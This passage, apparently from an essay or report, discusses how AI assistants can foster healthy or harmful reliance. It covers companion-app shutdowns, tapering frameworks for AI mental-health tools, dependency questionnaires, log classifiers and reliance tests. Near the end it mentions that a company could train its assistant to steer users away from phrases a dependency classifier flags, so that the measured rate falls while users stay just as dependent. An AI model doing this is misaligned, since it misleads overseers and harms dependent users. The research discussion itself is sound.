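Before the auction, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the sale of users' data, Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that they put the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Keeping minors' accounts out of the sale meets only part of their objection, because about 19 million other accounts could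 still pass to an owner their users didn't choose.

For these adults, continuity and privacy conflict. Someone who wants to keep a companion needs the new owner to have their conversations, but someone who was thinking of leaving may not want a stranger to have them. A company can respect both wishes by letting people download or delete their records before the sale.

### A framework for planned and unplanned endings

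Kelly and colleagues want developers of AI mental health tools to plan for the ending before anyone uses them. They distinguish four scenarios, based on whether the developer planned the ending and whether users knew about it in time to prepare.

| | Users have notice | Users have no notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | The service has a scheduled end date and reduces its support beforehand | An update or new policy changes how the assistant behaves |
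| **Unplanned** | A security problem forces a shutdown after a brief warning | The servers fail, or the developer runs out of money |

Replika's 2023 update fits one of the four scenarios that Kelly and colleagues describe, a planned change without notice. They list insolvency under another, sudden loss, but Character.AI's service has so far survived its owner's bankruptcy. In any of the four, users may lose access completely or keep access to a system whose personality has changed so much that Kelly and colleagues call it "zombie AI".

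When there is time, they recommend their "scaffold then fade" approach, in which the user can adjust how fast the assistant withdraws its support. Users learn about this and agree to it before they begin. If the service is going to close, users get a minimum notice period and repeated reminders of what will change and what help will remain.

When there is no time for a taper, Kelly and colleagues want the assistant to explain why it is closing and acknowledge that people may reasonably be upset. Users should be able to export their conversations and a short plan listing their goals, the skills they have practised and what to do in a crisis. They should already have a list of local services and crisis lines from when they signed up.

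People with severe depression or suicidal thoughts would get a longer taper and an earlier referral, and a human would oversee the process where possible. But many people use these tools because they can't get a therapist, so Kelly and colleagues want the basic protections to work automatically.

People may not commit to an assistant if they hear on the first day that its help is temporary. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this risk but cite the lower dropout in time-limited therapy as a reason for optimism. That evidence is weak even for human therapists, so developers would have to test how users respond.

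Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and Kelly and colleagues say it "remains to be validated". They would rather keep some access open than end it completely. For example, a patient might finish therapy but keep using the assistant, which could alert the therapist to signs of a relapse. The patient would have to agree to this, since someone would still be monitoring what they write.

A taper is compatible with a user's wish to keep access to the assistant if its purpose is to help the user need the assistant less, not to lock them out.

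### A twelve-week plan for the shopkeeper

Suppose the shopkeeper's anxiety is mild and he tells his assistant he would like to stop needing it at night. He agrees to the plan below, which combines spaced sessions with the kind of user control that Kelly and colleagues propose. The numbers are illustrative, and no trial has tested them.

Each evening he rates his worry from 0 to 10. His average in the first week is 4. He moves to the next step only if his average for the past week is 5 or lower and he has met the condition in the last column.

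| Weeks | Planned conversations | What the assistant does | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Every night | Teaches a short routine: write down the worry, list the evidence for and against it, and choose one thing to do in the morning | He has completed the routine with help on at least eight nights |
| 3–4 | Every night, after he has tried the routine himself | Comments on what he has written | He has started the routine without a prompt on at least ten nights |
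| 5–6 | Four nights a week | Discusses how he managed on the other nights | He has settled without the assistant on at least four of the six nights off |
| 7–8 | Two nights a week | Helps him apply the routine to a harder worry, such as a large unpaid bill | He has settled alone on at least eight of the ten nights off, and has made most of the phone calls he planned |
| 9–10 | One afternoon a week | Reviews the week and helps him write a plan for setbacks | He has used the routine for a worry that has nothing to do with the shop |
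| 11–12 | One review at the end | Goes over what has changed and what he wants to do next | – |

The conditions cover what he does as well as how he feels, because two quiet weeks in the shop could lower his ratings even if he had learned nothing. The phone calls matter because he could sleep well simply by not contacting his suppliers, and the plan would then be helping him avoid the problem.

The plan covers only his nights. He can keep using the assistant for orders and messages to suppliers, and he can make a separate plan later if he wants to depend on it less for those too.

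Each Sunday the assistant reminds him what will change in the coming week, and he can postpone it. If he hasn't met a condition, he stays at the same step for another week. The plan therefore takes at least twelve weeks, and it may take longer, since many courses of therapy run past their agreed end. In the second week he copies the routine onto paper, so he still has it if the service fails or closes.

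He can ask for an extra conversation on any night. The assistant asks what he has already tried, then helps him whatever the answer is. If he needs more than two extra conversations in a week, he goes back one step for two weeks rather than starting over. He has short check-ins one month and three months after the review, and he can return to any step if the worry comes back.

**When to pause.** If he falls ill, a relative dies or his shop is burgled, he stays at the current step until life is calmer. A bad week with an obvious cause doesn't mean he has failed to learn the routine.

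**When to stop.** The assistant should stop reducing its help if any of these things happen:

- He says he no longer wants to continue.
- His worry averages 7 or more for a week, he starts having panic attacks, or he can't open the shop.
- He talks to a different chatbot on most of his nights off.
- He mentions thoughts of suicide or of harming himself.

How the assistant should respond depends on the reason. If he has changed his mind, it should resume the nightly conversations without arguing. If his anxiety has become much worse, it should also encourage him to see a doctor or therapist, because a plan for mild anxiety no longer suits him. If he has moved to another chatbot, it can ask whether he still wants to cut down, since he has only changed where he gets help. If he mentions suicide, it should immediately give him crisis contacts and urge him to reach someone who can be with him.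 He shouldn't resume the taper without a clinician's advice.

If he enjoys the weekly conversation, he can keep it after the review in week 12. Before he decides, he could skip it for two weeks and see how he sleeps.

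## How healthy and harmful reliance can be told apart

The shopkeeper can learn something about his reliance by skipping a few conversations and seeing how he sleeps. A company with millions of users needs other methods, such as asking them about their reliance, analysing what they write to the assistant, or testing how they manage without it.

### Asking people

In *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) describe a questionnaire about care dependency, their term for depending on a therapist or treatment. They developed it with 742 psychiatric outpatients in the Netherlands. Patients rate 18 statements, grouped into three subscales, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (fully agree).

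| Subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Submissive dependency | 5 | "I present all my decisions to my therapist" |
| Need for contact | 4 | "I have a need for contact with my therapist" |
| Lack of perceived alternatives | 9 | "Only my therapist can help me with my problems" |

Geurtzen and colleagues also threw out some statements about the emotional bond, such as "My therapist really understands me", because they decided that these described a normal, healthy relationship. Agreement with the bond statements correlated at only 0.24 with agreement that "I am dependent on my treatment", compared with 0.60 for the lack of perceived alternatives. Seeing no other way to get better was therefore much closer to what patients meant by dependence than feeling close to the therapist was.

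People in therapy may see no alternative to their therapist because the next one is two hours' drive away, or because they have come to think little of the help their friends would give. Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that therapy can make friends and family seem less helpful, much as people in a relationship tend to find other potential partners less attractive. An assistant that replies in seconds could likewise make a friend who replies the next day seem less helpful.

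In a study by Geurtzen and colleagues, patients who scored higher on dependency had more severe symptoms but better relationships with their therapists. The researchers had expected worse relationships, on the theory that dependency is a side effect of treatment. They questioned patients only once, so they couldn't tell whether dependency had made treatment better or worse.

Glanert and colleagues followed 100 patients through an eight-week day programme for depression in Germany. The patients filled in the care dependency questionnaire four times and reported their depressive symptoms every week. In the main analysis, only one of the questionnaire's three subscales, lack of perceived alternatives, was clearly linked to depression. Each extra point on that subscale was associated with a depression score 0.44 points higher on a scale from 0 to 27 (standard error 0.21). When the researchers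 added 75 patients from an earlier version of the programme, all three subscales were linked to depression.

The effect is small, and its cause is unclear. Patients who see no alternative to their therapist may try fewer things that could help them. But hopelessness is common in depression, so their depression may keep them from seeing alternatives. Dependency and depression both fell during the programme, and treatment may have reduced each separately. To settle this, researchers would at least need to show which tends to change first in the same person.

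Patients' dependency fell while they were still seeing their therapists, with the lack of perceived alternatives down 0.70 standard deviations between weeks 2 and 8. There was no untreated group, so the programme may not have caused the fall. Still, someone who depends heavily on a helper in week 2 may not by week 8, so a designer who measures dependence only once could mistake an early phase for a lasting problem.

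#### Questionnaires about AI

The Large Language Model Dependency Scale, or LLM-D12, applies a similar approach to AI assistants. It has six statements about *instrumental dependency*, or relying on a model for tasks and decisions, and six about *relational dependency*, or treating it as company. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) gives "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" as an example of an instrumental statement and "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" as an example of a relational one.

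Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, criticize most rival questionnaires, which borrow from addiction research, for combining the two in a single score. They gave a Spanish version of the LLM-D12 to 386 people and found that its two subscales measure related but distinct things, as in the English and Arabic versions. People who scored higher on either subscale also tended to score higher on internet addiction and to trust their model more.

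Separate scores would help distinguish the translator, who would score high only on the instrumental subscale, from the shopkeeper, who would probably score high on both. Tran and colleagues also stress that a high score doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong.

Some of the LLM-D12's relational statements, such as one about sharing details of one's private life, resemble the bond statements that Geurtzen and colleagues threw out, so a high relational score may partly reflect closeness rather than dependence. The instrumental statements are mostly about decisions, so a blind man who makes all his own decisions but can't read his letters without the assistant might get a low score. Because Tran and colleagues recruited only people who used a model almost daily or felt dependent on one, their results can't show how common dependence is.

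Questionnaires based on addiction can also fail to match people's own judgments of whether they are dependent. When Milton and colleagues compared several of these questionnaires with what young adults said about themselves, the 74 people who called themselves dependent scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale, as did the 216 who didn't.

| Statement | Scale | Typical answer, dependent | Typical answer, others |
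|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always needing chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Being unable to bear losing access | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |

People who felt more dependent tended to agree more with the scales' statements, so the scales are of some use. But a researcher who counted as dependent only those who agreed overall would have missed most of the people who called themselves dependent.

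Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match people's experience. The young adults mostly associated dependence with using a chatbot constantly, for everything, and with handing over their thinking, but the scales focus on craving and distress. The scales could therefore fail to identify a student who can't start an essay without a chatbot but feels no craving for it. Someone who uses a chatbot constantly but could easily stop might count as dependent under the young adults' view. Milton and colleagues didn't use the LLM-D12, which might have matched people's accounts better.

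Any questionnaire also requires people to predict how they would react to losing an assistant, and many have never been without one for more than a few hours.

### Reading conversations

Conversation logs can show behavior that people might forget or be unwilling to report in a survey, such as promising to stop asking about a symptom and then asking again.

Nguyen and colleagues studied Character.AI and Replika chat histories donated by 110 adults, excluding histories that were only role-play. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours that may point to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people labelled each history, and the researchers kept only the labels that most of these labellers agreed on.

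At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the 114 histories, and a harm connected with the AI appeared in 10.5%. The higher figure includes mild cases, because a single message was enough for a history to count. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one example was a person asking a chatbot about its life as a spy.

Behaviours closer to the ordinary idea of overreliance were much rarer. In five histories, people said that only the AI could meet their needs. In five, possibly including some of the same ones, they said they no longer needed to talk to others. Only one history showed someone compulsively coming back. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few histories. They appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, and 61% of those messages came from five histories.

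The 10.5% figure also has problems. One of the harms on the list is dependency, which overlaps by definition with depending on the AI for emotional support, so the two will tend to occur together. Other harms had little to do with overreliance. One man was upset because Replika responded by asking for his name when he told it that his wife had cheated on him. He might have been just as upset if he had never used the app before.

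#### How well software finds the signs

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open AI models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the 14 behaviours. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one version of a detector met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The best detector scored 0.93 for letting the AI judge emotional matters and 0.70 for treating it as a companion.

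None of the detectors found any case of someone no longer needing other people or compulsively returning to the assistant. These behaviours were the rarest in the histories and are among the most worrying.

In ordinary use, a much larger share of the detectors' alarms would be false, because the behaviour they look for is rarer than it was in the tests. One in five test messages showed the behaviour, but in the full set of histories, people let the AI judge emotional matters in only 87 of 12,726 messages.

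Suppose that in such a test, with 100 real cases and 400 other messages, a detector finds 90 of the real cases and wrongly flags 10 of the other messages (2.5%), so 90% of its alarms are correct. If it did equally well on all 12,726 messages, it would find about 78 of the 87 real cases but also raise about 316 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The real proportion could be higher, because half of the other messages in the tests showed related behaviours, which are easier to confuse with the target.

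Among the 63 donors whose messages had usable dates, the typical donated history covered about two and a half hours. Finding out whether nightly conversations were replacing friends would require following a user for much longer.

#### What happens when the AI is unavailable

*Who's in Charge?* assessed reliance with a classifier, itself a version of Claude, that was instructed to focus on one question: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the person can function normally, the classifier should find no dependency, however much they use the AI. The instructions describe four levels of dependency.

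| Level | What the person is like without the AI | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Functions normally | Someone preparing confidently for a performance review |
| Mild | Uncomfortable, but still functions | A medical student who finds it strange to study alone |
| Moderate | Distressed, and has difficulty functioning | Someone who comes back three times in a day about a conflict with their boss |
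| Severe | Can't function | Someone who asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat |

This question is close to the definition of dependence used here, and it avoids treating long or intimate conversations as a problem. But the levels are hard to tell apart. The instructions give one example of moderate dependency that another reader might well call mild. A person with chronic anxiety uses the AI three or four times a week, sees a therapist and has a supportive partner. When the AI is unavailable, this person texts the partner or does breathing exercises, which takes longer but works.

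The classifier chose the same level as a human labeller 74% of the time, and was within one step 96% of the time. But one step may be the difference between a person who is uncomfortable without the AI and one who can't cope. The comparison also used only 50 conversations.

The Decoder puts the rate of reliance and dependency at about 1 in 2,500 conversations. It doesn't specify severity, but its figures almost certainly refer to severe cases, because its figure for vulnerable users matches the one *Who's in Charge?* reports for severe vulnerability. The researchers found moderate or severe reliance in 3,850 of the 1.5 million conversations they examined, or about 1 in 390. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,500 would mean 40,000 severe cases daily.

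These are rates for conversations, not people. A user who says in ten conversations that he can't cope alone would count ten times, while an equally dependent user who never says so wouldn't be counted. Anthropic gives "I can't get through my day without you" as an example of what the classifier looks for. The blind man has no reason to write anything like that when he uploads a letter from his bank. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't check what anyone did during an outage.

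Transcripts are even less informative about skills. *Who's in Charge?* focuses on whether people's beliefs are accurate and their decisions are their own, so it treats a lost skill as important only if it affects those beliefs or decisions. It gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Its instructions likewise don't count it as harmful delegation when a student submits a science paper that the AI wrote, although they acknowledge that this could undermine learning. A log of that conversation would show what work the student delegated, but someone would have to question her to find out whether she understands the science.

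### Testing what people do

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues propose a way to measure whether people follow advice when they should. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Two ratios describe how well they use the advice:

Relative AI reliance = wrong answers the person changes to match correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

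Relative self-reliance = correct answers the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was correct at first and the advice was wrong

AI reliance and self-reliance are each scored from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, while someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

Suppose the translator checks 200 idioms this way. In 30 cases she is wrong at first and the assistant is right. She changes her answer in 27 of them, so her AI reliance is 0.9. In another 10 cases she is right at first and the assistant is wrong. She keeps her answer in only 4 of them, so her self-reliance is 0.4.

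The assistant has corrected 27 of her mistakes and introduced 6 new ones, a net gain of 21. If she had accepted everything it suggested, she would have gained 30 correct answers and lost 10, a net gain of 20. Her overall accuracy would be almost the same as that of someone who never checks. The self-reliance ratio shows that she gives up correct answers too easily.

These ratios work only when there is a correct answer, so they can't be applied to the shopkeeper's nights. They also become less reliable as assistants improve. If the assistant were wrong in only two such cases out of 200, the translator's self-reliance score would be based on two idioms. Researchers could plant wrong advice in a test, but a company could hardly do this to people using the product for work. Answering before seeing the advice is also practice in itself, so people may rely on advice differently in the test than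 in ordinary use.

#### Tests with the assistant switched off

Tests of unaided performance are useful only for skills the person needs. Each test should use new problems of equal difficulty, and the later test should take place at least a day after the person last used the assistant, so that the result doesn't just reflect annoyance at losing it. People also need a reason to try, because otherwise they may skip problems they could solve.

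#### Days without the assistant

An unaided test can show whether the shopkeeper knows how to calm himself down, but not whether he can do it at one in the morning. A planned day without the assistant is a better test of that. He would agree to the day in advance and note how distressed he was, what he managed to do, what he put off and what he used instead of the assistant. He would keep the same notes on an ordinary day for comparison.

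The notes on substitutes matter because someone who switched to a second chatbot would look independent in the first one's logs. Some participants in the four-day study by Oh and colleagues made this switch.

One day without the assistant isn't enough to tell a lost ability from the ordinary trouble of changing a routine. If the trouble is only the change of routine, the second and third days should go better. A person who is just as stuck on the third day probably has neither the skill nor another way to get help.

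People can prepare for a planned day without their assistant, so it probably reveals less dependence than a sudden outage would. Outages are harder to study, because nobody knows in advance when to measure people, and those who complain online aren't typical users. The most direct evidence comes from permanent losses, such as the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Some users were distressed, which shows that they depended on their companions but not that the relationships had harmed them, since people also grieve for good friends.

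Some people shouldn't take part in such tests. Nobody should ask a person with suicidal thoughts to go a day without the support they use, or ask a blind man to go a day without the assistant that reads him his mail unless someone else can read it to him.

### Two users with the same hours

Suppose two junior developers, Leila and Marek, each use the same assistant for ten hours a week from January to June. Leila tries to find each bug herself and then asks the assistant what she has missed. Marek pastes in the error message and copies the solution. Both take a test, scored out of 100, on finding bugs in unfamiliar code. A control group of similar developers who work without an assistant takes the same test. All the numbers are invented.

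| | Hours a week | With assistant, June | Alone, January | Alone, June | Change alone | Change compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 10 | 85 | 50 | 64 | +14 | +6 |
| Marek | 10 | 85 | 50 | 44 | −6 | −14 |
| Control group | 0 | – | 50 | 58 | +8 | – |

The last column is the person's change minus the control group's change. For Leila that is 14 − 8 = 6, and for Marek it is −6 − 8 = −14.

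The control group matters because junior developers usually improve during six months at work. Without it, all 14 points of Leila's gain would seem to come from her assistant, when she would probably have gained about 8 anyway. The control group can also reveal a loss that comparing a developer's earlier and later scores would miss. If Marek had scored 54 in June, he would have improved by 4 points but still finished 4 points behind similar developers.

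Results for one person are uncertain, however. If a developer's score typically varies by 5 points from day to day, the difference between two tests will typically vary by about 7 (5 × √2). Leila's 6-point advantage could then easily be luck. Marek's 14-point disadvantage would be harder to explain by luck, but he might have had a bad spring for reasons unrelated to the assistant. To learn how the assistant affects developers in general, a company would have to randomly assign many of them to different ways of working.

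Leila and Marek would look the same to the company if it checked only their hours of use, and checking their scores with the assistant as well would strengthen that impression. Changes in hours could mislead it further. By autumn, Leila might need the assistant for only four hours a week and seem to be losing interest, while Marek might need it for sixteen and look like a success. A third developer whose hours fell to zero might have learned everything he wanted or moved to a competitor.

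People who use chatbots more often are more likely to feel dependent on them. A company could therefore use frequency of use to decide whom to invite to a test, but it shouldn't substitute frequency for the test result.

### A combined test

None of these methods is enough alone, but together they can answer four questions about one person's use of an assistant for one purpose:

1. **Skill.** Does the person need this skill, and if so, are they getting worse at it or falling behind similar people who don't use the assistant?
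2. **Distress.** How do they feel on a planned day without the assistant, and what are they unable to do?
3. **Alternatives.** Is there another tool or person they could turn to, and would they?
4. **Endorsement.** Once they have seen the answers to the other questions, do they want to go on as before?

The question about endorsement comes last because people can't judge what they don't know. If Marek says he is happy with how he works, that is stronger evidence in July, after he has seen his score, than in May.

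| | Skill | Distress | Alternatives | Endorsement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Holds steady | Little | Dictionaries | Yes | Healthy reliance |
| Blind man | Not relevant | His letters go unread | Few | Yes | Healthy dependence that needs a backup |
| Marek | Falling, and he needs it | Some | Colleagues | No | Overreliance |
| Shopkeeper | Gets no practice at calming down | Sleeps badly | None he would use | No | Overreliance |

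The four answers are more useful for deciding what to do than as a single score. The blind man needs a second way to get his letters read, and Marek needs practice. A single score would be misleading because the blind man would lose points for distress and alternatives, although nothing is wrong with how he uses the assistant. It would also give Marek points for having colleagues, even though he is losing a skill his job requires.

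Cases are hardest to judge when the answers conflict. A woman may tell the assistant everything, see her friends less each month, and say after looking at all the results that she prefers it this way. If users should decide for themselves, the assistant should respect her choice, but it has reason to ask her again in a few months, because she may lose her friends if she reconsiders too late.

How an assistant responds to signs of harmful reliance should also depend on how strong the evidence is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if someone keeps deferring to an AI on emotional matters, it could ask for their own judgment before giving a recommendation, or offer several possibilities instead of one answer. If the AI does this by mistake, the person loses a few seconds. They argue that more intrusive steps need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic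 step, such as cutting off access.

### Privacy and gaming

To apply this test, a company would need to know what its users can't do, what upsets them and whom they could turn to. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for signs of dependence could itself become surveillance, especially if the company kept the results as user profiles or used them to increase engagement. Such records would also be very valuable for sales, because they would identify the users who can't cope without the product.

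A company could reduce this risk by letting people take the test themselves and keep the results on their own devices. It would then know less about its users as a group, but volunteers could share their results with outside researchers. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models on their own computers so that the donated conversations never reached another company. But the conversations contained details about partners and relatives who had never agreed to take part.

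Users can also distort the results. If a high distress score led an assistant to reduce its help, people who were afraid of losing that help would learn to say they were fine. Those who most needed support would have the strongest reason to hide their distress. A student who wanted to show progress could deliberately do badly on the first test. Some people would probably use AI in the unaided test, as some participants did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot.

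A company has more ways to game the test than its users do. It could choose easy problems for the unaided test, or ask people whether they endorse their reliance just after a pleasant conversation. It could train its assistant to steer people away from phrases that a classifier would flag, which would lower the measured rate of dependence without making anyone less dependent. It could also leave out people who had cancelled, some of whom may have left because they felt they were losing control.

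What counts as too much reliance also depends on who decides. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that any list of warning signs contains assumptions about how people ought to seek comfort, and that these assumptions may be unfair to people who have few other places to find it. For example, a researcher with a large family may too readily see a problem in a widower who talks to Replika every evening. Users and clinicians should therefore help set the thresholds. An auditor who doesn't work for the company should choose the tests and the people who take them, including some who have stopped using the assistant.
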